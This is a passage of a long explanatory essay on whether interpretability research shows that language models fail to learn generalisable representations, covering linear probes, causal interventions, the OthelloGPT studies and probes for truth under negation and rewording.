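# Does interpretability show that language models fail to learn representations that support general inference?

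## The claim and the argument behind it

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Systems built on them converse, translate, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems. Interpretability research tries to explain how they do this. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence, and try to work out what those numbers represent and which of them affect the output.

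Some researchers have concluded from this work that language models do not learn the kind of internal representation that would let them reason correctly about things unlike their training data. Others have examined the internals of similar models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

The disagreement is roughly about which of two market-stall assistants a language model resembles. Both sell apples at 40 pence each. One reads the price from a card that lists every quantity from one to twelve, and the other multiplies. Their answers are the same for any order of up to twelve apples. When a customer asks for seventeen, the assistant who multiplies says £6.80, but the one with the card can't answer. On the pessimistic view, language models resemble the assistant with the card, though with a far larger card.

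Earlier machine learning systems gave some grounds for the suspicion. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes an image classifier that tended to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training set. Another system played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Both had learned a heuristic, a rule that gives useful answers on a limited range of inputs without computing the general function. Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models also rely on such heuristics. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, they split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

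More recent work is divided in the same way. On the sceptical side, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) concludes that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar phrasing. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) concludes that a model can excel at its training task without learning the structure it would need for new tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune et al., 2025) argues that better performance does not necessarily mean better representations. On the favourable side, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) concludes that models build structured representations from a prompt and use them for inference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) concludes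 that a small shared set of representations supports flexible reasoning.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (whole words or pieces of words). A transformer's basic training task is to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. It produces text by adding one likely token at a time and running again on the longer sequence.

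The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts them based on the surrounding text, using weights learned in training. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every context but can end up encoding that this bank is beside a river.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to it, so that in the notation of Xu and colleagues the vector after layer ℓ is

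$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{\ell,k} + m_\ell$$

where the *a* terms come from the layer's *K* attention heads and *m* from its feed-forward part. Because layers add to the stream, later layers can still read what an early layer wrote. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, weights them, and adds the resulting mixture of their contents to the current stream. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it".

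Feed-forward layers, also known as multi-layer perceptrons, combine the information that attention has gathered at a single position and add associated information from the model's weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a feed-forward layer that might combine "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" and then add that the bridge is in San Francisco.

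A representation is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. Researchers often break representations down into features, which are directions or units that each stand for one property. The further a vector extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the model represents that property. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

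Researchers test whether a model's internal activity contains a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from that activity. A linear probe takes the activity vector *x*, computes *w·x + b*, and classifies the property as present if the result is positive. Researchers fit *w* and *b* using labelled examples. If a probe can reliably predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then the activity contains that information.

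Finding information in a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use an intervention, in which they delete part of the activity or patch in activity from another input and observe the effect. If deleting the information about singular and plural makes the model write the wrong verb forms, then the model was relying on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that an intervention supports only a claim about how one edit affects one measure of behaviour over one set of prompts.

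### The argument in premises

The sceptical argument rarely appears written out in full. A reasonable reconstruction has three premises:

1. Inference beyond training patterns requires representations that are stable across contexts, used in the computation and available for new tasks.
2. Interpretability studies find that language models lack such representations.
3. The models and tasks studied are a fair sample of language models and what they do.

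Therefore language models fail to learn representations that support generalisable inference. Generalisable inference here means reaching correct conclusions on inputs or tasks whose solution pattern was not in the training data.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises. But anyone convinced that some language model reasons correctly about material truly unlike its training data has to reject one of the premises, at least for that model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count competition-level mathematics among the things the best models increasingly do well. This is some evidence that one of the premises is false, but its strength depends on whether the solution patterns were really absent from the training data, which outsiders usually cannot check.

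The first premise seems nearly obvious at the stall, since a card that stops at twelve cannot give the price of seventeen, but it is less obvious when more prices can be added to the card. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Language models differ from this machine because, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Still, a model with a very large number of narrow rules, each correct for a small range of inputs, could give correct answers on many unfamiliar inputs without any one representation that was stable across all of them. The premise is therefore safest for inputs that none of the model's existing rules cover, and it needs a separate defence for the rest.

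A more careful sceptic distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation instead of claiming that models rely on memorised tables. Interpolation means handling cases that sit among well-covered training examples, while extrapolation means handling cases where training gives little or no support. Suppose a shop assistant has a card listing prices by quantity, and the entry for seven is smudged. Working out that price from the entries for six and eight is interpolation. Working out the price of seventeen, when the card doesn't go that high, is extrapolation. On this view, which Millière and Buckner describe without fully endorsing, language models mostly succeed at interpolation but are unreliable at extrapolation.

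The second premise is hard to assess largely because the word "lack" is ambiguous. A representation might be missing altogether, present but unused, or used only in some contexts, and testing each possibility requires a different experiment. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model contains a mixture of memorised fragments, statistics about word sequences, shallow heuristics and much more general mechanisms. They think the useful question is which of these handles a given task. If they are right, the second premise may be true of a model on one task and false on another, so a sceptic has to specify the task.

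The third premise gets the least discussion, though the argument depends heavily on it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on a single domain, such as the moves of a board game or the positions of planets. These networks are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what was in the training data and what a correct representation of the domain would have to contain, and usually knows neither for a large general-purpose model. But a network that has only ever processed board-game moves is a language model only in a loose sense, and extending findings about it to a system trained on trillions of words requires a separate argument.

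### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept the conclusion do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some hold that language models never learn such representations. Mitchell quotes a similar claim about intelligence in general by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". No number of failures can prove that models never learn these representations. That would take an argument from the architecture or the training task, and a single well-documented counterexample would refute the claim. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers train models to predict the next token, that predicting tokens is all the models do. This inference mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does,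 and it leaves out the later rounds of training that optimise models for other things.

A more moderate claim is that language models often fail to learn such representations. This claim can be true despite counterexamples, but supporting it requires some idea of how often models fail, which models fail, and on which tasks, so it depends heavily on the third premise. Haller and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues are probably best read as making claims of this kind, though the wording can vary. Haller and colleagues write in their abstract that models "may learn" shallow representations, and in their introduction that their results "suggest that LLMs learn" them.

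The most modest version of the claim is that training does not guarantee that language models will learn such representations. Kumar and colleagues argue for something like this. They question the hope that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow, and raise the possibility that in practice this does not happen. They avoid implying that every network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, must have the defect they describe. This version needs much less evidence. A few clear cases in which a network performs well with badly organised internals would support it, even if those cases are not typical. Finding good representations in other networks would not refute it, because training can produce them often without guaranteeing them. Similarly, the stall owner has only ever heard correct prices for small orders, and although the assistant may well be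 multiplying, the owner cannot tell from those prices alone.

The favourable findings count against some of these versions more than others. If Xu and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues are right about the models they studied, the "never" version is false. Whether the "often" version is also false depends on how typical their tasks are. Both results could be correct without weakening the claim about assurance.

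### Four kinds of "beyond training"

Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike a model's training data, but the term is vague unless they specify how the input differs. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and sorted their tests into six types, including generalisation to new combinations, new tasks, other languages and other domains of text. A coarser division into four types is enough for the interpretability evidence.

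New wording changes the form of an input but not its content. For example, a customer at the stall might ask for "half a dozen" instead of six, or ask in French. Haller and colleagues create such inputs by adding typos to statements, translating them, or rearranging them into the word order of the film character Yoda.

When the values are new, the same operation is applied to unfamiliar items, as with seventeen apples. A classic example from linguistics is the wug test, which Jean Berko introduced in 1958. A child hears an invented noun, "wug", and has to supply the plural. The child cannot have memorised "wugs", so the answer has to come from something more general than a stored list. The test is difficult to apply to a language model because, as Hupkes and colleagues observe, nobody can be sure that a word is new to the model without access to its training data.

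A new combination puts together facts or operations that a model learned separately. For example, the customer wants five apples and three pears, and the assistant knows both prices but has never had that order. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) has a small artificial version of this, which shows that novelty comes in degrees. One operation replaces each letter of a string with the letter thirteen places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. A test is in distribution if it uses the same transformations as the training data. It is compositional if it chains together transformations from training in a new combination. Tests are more novel still if only some of the transformations in the chain are familiar, and most novel if none are.

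A new task is a different question about a familiar subject. Suppose a customer asks how many 40-pence apples a five-pound note will buy. The answer is twelve, with 20 pence change, but knowing how to price an order is not enough to work that out. Vafa and colleagues take their example from astronomy. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of the planets very precisely but could not be used for problems other than predicting orbits. Newton's laws yield the ellipses and also the forces between bodies, along with much else.

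The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. Translation could count as new wording or as a new task, and an operation that a model was never trained on is arguably a new task too. The division still matters because each kind has different requirements. New wording requires many different surface forms to produce the same internal state. New values require the computation that acts on that state to be general. A new combination requires one step to produce its result in a form that the next step can use. A new task requires the state to be available to computations that training never paired it with.

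A system can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. If the assistant with the card knew four languages, they could handle new wording but still couldn't price seventeen apples. The assistant who multiplies may be able to price any number of apples but not understand an order in French. A third might multiply flawlessly in every language but never have learned to divide.

Measurements on real models suggest that this happens in practice. Millière and Buckner report that on artificial language benchmarks, standard transformers are nearly perfect at placing known words in familiar grammatical structures but fail almost completely at building structures they did not meet in training. Both tests involve new combinations, so the gap is within one of the four kinds. The size of the gap is disputed, because later work traced part of the failure to quirks in how the benchmark encoded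 its answers, and performance improved markedly once researchers removed those quirks.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) provides a more direct test. It tracked models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, and compared their scores on several out-of-distribution test sets. Scores were strongly correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and a pair with a positive correlation in one model could have a negative one in another. A study that finds fragility under rewording therefore supports the second premise only for wording, and leaves open whether the same model can handle new values, combinations or tasks. Similarly, a model that handles new combinations may still fail when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way.

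## What a model encodes and what it uses

Testing the second premise, that language models lack suitable representations, takes both probes and interventions, and each can mislead.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on labelled inputs and record the activity vector *x* for each one, at a chosen layer and token position. They then look for weights *w* and a number *b* that make

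$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The fitting procedure minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *yᵢ* is the correct label, 1 or 0, for example *i*. The sum penalises confident mistakes heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training examples. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

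Researchers score the probe on carefully chosen examples it has not seen. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes of this form on states from a model's written-out reasoning, to predict whether patching a state into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. States from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so the study never tests a probe on a chain it was trained on. In one of the models only 17% of patches worked, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. The study therefore uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

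### What a high score leaves open

A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. Similarly, a visitor to a market stall might read every price from a sheet behind the counter, even if the seller has never looked at it.

A model's activity can't carry more information about a property than the input does, so what matters is whether the model has put that information into a more usable form. A powerful probe can make this hard to tell, because it may compute the property itself. A large enough probe could do so even if the activity were just a compressed copy of the input.

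In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model encodes or the probe's own ability to memorise. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "apple" is always in class 3 and "weigh" always in class 7. Researchers then train the same kind of probe on those labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its accuracy would be little evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. Researchers also commonly train the probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

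Neither check helps much when the property of interest is correlated with something simpler. For example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used probes to classify a model's states as deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning, with 100% accuracy at a layer four-fifths of the way through the network. But the three types of problem also came in different formats, and format explained the whole separation. Causal experiments found no link between the probed pattern and the model's reasoning.

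One remedy is to work out how well the simple cues do without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. A probe's score *R* then becomes

$$U = \frac{R - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

which is the share of the available room that the probe recovers. Garg applied this to published probes and got mixed results. For places around the world, fragments of spelling in a place's name already predict its coordinates fairly well (an *R²* of 0.61), but probes on the Llama-2 models recover 63–77% of the room above that. For places within New York City the spelling floor is 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are too close to it, or below it, to show that the models have a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94–0.98, but a classifier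 that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.92–0.98.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) makes a harsher criticism of a related method, property inference, which trains a simple model to predict, from a word's vector, the features that people list for the thing the word names. The study used vectors from BERT, an older language model, and three datasets of human-listed features. On one dataset, the predictions scored 0.25 on a measure of how well the top ten predicted features matched the real list. Predicting the lists from themselves by the same procedure scored only 0.27, so the dataset and method left almost no room for a higher score.

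They then scrambled the features and ran the method again. They described the scrambled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but their own table shows 0.10 against 0.25 on that dataset, 0.06 against 0.18 on another, and 0.30 against 0.74 on the third. Structure that has nothing to do with meaning seems to account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the score. A different test is more damaging. When they replaced each word's correct category with a random one, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, though categories are only part of each list and the rest stayed intact. The experiment is a good reason to distrust raw scores, but it is weak evidence for the second premise. It used the vectors that BERT assigns to words before its first layer has done any processing, so it could not have detected inference from context.

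### What interventions add, and how they mislead

Interventions on a model's internals test whether it uses the information it encodes. In the most convincing ones, researchers predict a specific new output in advance, because almost any large enough edit will change the output somehow.

Setting part of a model's activity to zero may create a vector that no input would produce. Later layers learned to process ordinary activity, so their output may degrade because the vector is unusual, whether or not they used the deleted information. Replacing the activity with its average, or with activity from another real input, reduces this risk. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size helps to show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

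A subtler problem is that an edit can work by creating a causal route that the model does not normally use. Suppose that a number *a* in the activity is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Another number, *b*, is 0 for every ordinary input, but a negative value would make later layers produce a plural verb. The model normally determines whether a verb is singular or plural from some other part of its activity. Patching the value along the direction that mixes *a* and *b* equally, from a plural sentence into a singular one, moves (*a*, *b*) from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The verb then becomes plural because *b* is negative.

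The part of this direction that carries information about number has no effect on the verb. The patch changes the verb by moving another part, which carries no information about number until then. A researcher could easily mistake the whole direction for the model's representation of number, because it predicts number and changing it changes the verb. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. To guard against it, researchers can check that the part of the direction that affects later layers also varies with the property on ordinary inputs.

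Interventions can also miss representations that the model does use. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers may use information from other positions to recompute what an edit removed. If an edit at one layer has no effect, then, the representation may play no causal part in the response, or later layers may have restored it.

### The Othello board

The best-known attempt to overcome these difficulties uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip many times in a game, so although a list of moves determines the position on the board, working out that position requires keeping track of the flips.

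Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. It read each game as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and had to predict a legal next move. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal just 0.02% of the time.

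They then trained probes to detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine inputs in non-linear ways, got the error down to 1.7%. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed, because the non-linear probe itself might be computing the board from a record of the moves. The objection is reasonable but not decisive. The same probes had error rates of around 26% on an untrained network, so training had at least made the board much easier to recover.

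The interventions were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activity *x* step by step until the probe classified the disc as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *B′* is the altered board, *L* measures the difference between the probe's reading *p(x)* and *B′*, and *α* is the step size. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on *B′*. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted.

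They also tried boards that no legal game could reach. On these, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This partly answers the worry about unnatural activity, because if the edits had merely confused the later layers, the model would be unlikely to have produced the correct legal moves for them. An illusory direction is also an unlikely explanation, since the unused pathway would need to contain many of the rules of Othello.

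*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they targeted the wrong property. The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player. Linear probes for this property were up to 99.6% accurate.

The change of labels matters because "mine" switches between black and white every turn. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and a turn is +1 when "mine" means black and −1 otherwise, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A non-linear probe can recover this product, but a linear probe cannot, because it can add numbers but not multiply them. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, because the model may encode the same facts in other terms.

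Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped discs and 0.02 when they erased them. Mitchell writes that the result changed her mind about the earlier study, and that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

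Later work has mostly supported the claim that the model encodes the board linearly. Garg calculated that knowing who placed each disc, while ignoring all the flips, is enough to predict about 80% of the board. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74% in Garg's comparison, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. The "mine or yours" probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several variants of the rules, some on two variants at once, and linear probes could read the board in every variant.

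Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model seems to use both the board and something else.

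### Many small rules

None of this explains how the model works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found many narrow rules in the model. Roughly, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when someone has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 is already "mine". The model then takes more layers to reach the correct board, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

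The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For three-quarters of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward layer) that almost perfectly detects a small group of patterns including that one. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that the model also runs a single compact procedure.

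Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly accurately with short rules about the board. For each square, they then deleted the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move there legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions that contained the pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but they are not the whole mechanism. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposes a less local component, in which attention heads copy each disc's colour forward from earlier moves and other parts of the model then update the discs that have changed.

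The findings from 2022, 2023 and 2024 can all be true because they answer different questions. Li and colleagues showed that the model tracks the board and uses what it tracks. Nanda and colleagues identified the format of this representation, and Lin and colleagues described how the model computes it. Many separate rules of thumb can together produce a single correct representation that the rest of the model uses. The only claim that needs revising is Li and colleagues' suggestion that the representation is non-linear "in an essential way", which holds when pieces are labelled black and white but not when they are labelled "mine" and "yours".

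How much the local rules matter is harder to settle. Mitchell thinks they make the model resemble Ptolemy's epicycles, which gave accurate predictions without a compact theory. On her account, the board representation is causal but not abstract, and she doubts that it could easily adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board. That test would be unfair to this model, whose vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares, but her general point about abstraction stands.

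Readers of the 2024 post replied that a parallel machine may have no alternative to using many local rules. The obvious way to track the board is to update it one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, but the model has only eight layers. It also cannot feed a finished board from one position back into its early layers at the next. One reader compared the rules to a compiled program, which is also a long series of local checks. If a short description could generate all the local rules, they might amount to an algorithm. Nobody seems to have shown that such a description exists for this model, so "bag of heuristics" is still a fair summary of what researchers have found, but they have not ruled out something more systematic.

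The Othello results count against the strongest reading of "lack" in the second premise. The model's board representation remains accurate in games it never saw, and its predictions depend on that representation. But this evidence comes from a network trained on a single task with nearly unlimited data, and a version trained on championship games did much worse. Summarising earlier work, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that this version would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues report negative results on a separate question, whether even a good board representation is available for new tasks.

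Cao and colleagues also show that finding information in a model is much easier than establishing its role. Their probes on the model trained on random games can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move breaks the rule about empty squares, trapping discs or taking turns. The researchers leave open whether any of this information affects the model's predictions.

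### When the answer is worse than the activity

Language models sometimes contain better information than their answers suggest. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and made each invalid conclusion by changing the meaning of a valid one in a single way. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures left out of the probe's training.

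The larger models answered far better than chance. Qwen3-4B scored 93% and Phi-3.5-mini 92%. Qwen3-8B scored 85%, mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO, and it scored 94% when restricted to those two words. Probes on all three scored about 0.99. The large gap between what probes could read from a model's activity and what the model answered therefore appeared only in one very small model.

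Even there, the model's output scores contained the information. Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate a raw score, known as a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was positive for every conclusion, so the model always chose YES over NO. Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, because the examples re-centred the differences around zero and mostly preserved their order.

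The probe's score of 0.96 also overstates how much the model was inferring. A probe still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, which left the model nothing to infer from. Invalid conclusions often sound less plausible on their own, especially those made by adding or removing a "not". The best evidence of inference comes from invalid conclusions that swap the roles of two things but still sound natural. For those, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

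On balance the study counts against the second premise, or at least against one common argument for it. The small model had a fairly good representation of validity, even though its answers alone would suggest that it had none. The representation reached the output scores, but a badly placed threshold kept it from changing the answer. The model therefore failed to use what it encoded, though adjusting that threshold mostly corrects the failure. Villuri and colleagues did not edit the model's activity, so they have not shown that the pattern the probe found is what moves the scores. The structures were new to the probe, but it is not known whether they were new to the model.

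There is also some evidence on the other side, from the same small model. Villuri and colleagues described an ant walking on a grid and asked the model whether it ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other walks, so a position's plausibility did not show whether it was correct. The probe scored 0.70 for walks of two or three steps and 0.58, barely above guessing, for walks of four to six. The difference between the model's YES and NO scores did no better, at 0.54. A linear probe could have missed a representation in an unexpected format, as the first Othello probes did, but the model's output gave no sign of one either. For longer walks, the simplest explanation is that the model did not compute the ant's final position.

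## Whether the representation of truth survives a change of wording

A true sentence stays true if someone misspells a word in it or translates it into French. If a model's representation of truth does not survive such changes, the second premise holds for at least one important concept (truth) and one kind of novelty (new wording).

### Reading truth from a model's activity

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, is more likely to mention an old misconception. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from reference tables, and made false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row, such as another element's atomic number. They trained a non-linear probe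 on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% or 83%, depending on the model. One of the models scored only about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler sentences and larger models. In Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The probes might have been detecting plausible text, so the researchers also used sentences where plausibility and truth differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most likely is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at classifying sentences like these as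 true or false.

They also tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it to label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE, and changed its activity by adding a truth direction found from sentences about cities. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers for false sentences 85% of the way to those for true ones. Subtracting the direction moved the answers for true sentences 97% of the way to those for false ones. However, a direction found from likely and unlikely text moved the answers 70% and 54% of the way in the same two tests, so plausibility may account for part of the effect.

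### The word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81–83% on the original scientific facts but 37–41% on the negated ones. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected something that is merely correlated with truth in simple sentences.

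A score below 50% is more informative than a score of 50%, because it means the probe tends to get negated sentences backwards. A probe that detected whether two things belong together, like the Earth and orbiting the sun, would make this mistake.

*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 reply to this finding, proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One, *g*, separates true from false in every sentence. The other, *p*, does so in affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign in negated ones. The difference between true and false is then roughly *g + p* for affirmative sentences and *g − p* for negated ones. If a probe trained on affirmative sentences points along *g + p*, its separation of negated sentences is

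$$(g+p)\cdot(g-p) = \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2$$

The probe therefore works on negated sentences if *g* is longer, reverses them if *p* is longer, and guesses if the two are equal.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between *p* and *g* changes from layer to layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions between layers 4 and 10, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. At layer 7, *p* explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and *g* about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers *g* dominated and the probes also worked on negated sentences.

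Levinstein and Herrmann took activity from near the end of the network, so early layers can't explain their result, but the age of their model might. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, using six topics and eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The criterion was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. But Marks and Tegmark had also found that probes transfer better in larger models, so the failure on "not" seems to be a weakness of particular models and layers.

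### Retraining the probe

These studies mostly train a probe on one kind of sentence and test it on another. If the probe fails, the model could have stopped separating true from false, or it could be separating them along a direction the probe never learned. Haller and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by training a new probe on the reworded sentences and testing it on others reworded in the same way. Because the new probe can learn a new direction, they argue that if it still does badly, the failure comes from the model's representation.

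They tested ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their sentences came from Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set and from three question sets, MMLU (which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects), OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They paired each question with a right or wrong answer. They negated the sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into Yoda's word order. They also made one to five random character changes per sentence, or inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters.

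They measured truth in three ways. The first two were a linear probe and Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probe, both applied to the final token. The third, P(True), shows the model six examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

To measure how unfamiliar a sentence was, they used its perplexity, which for a sentence of *N* tokens is

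$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token *uᵢ* after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. For an OLMo model, whose training data is public, they checked this against how often the sentences' six-token sequences appear in that data. The correlation was −0.69, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect measure of familiarity. Azaria and Mitchell had pointed out that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Perplexity averages over length but does nothing about rare words.

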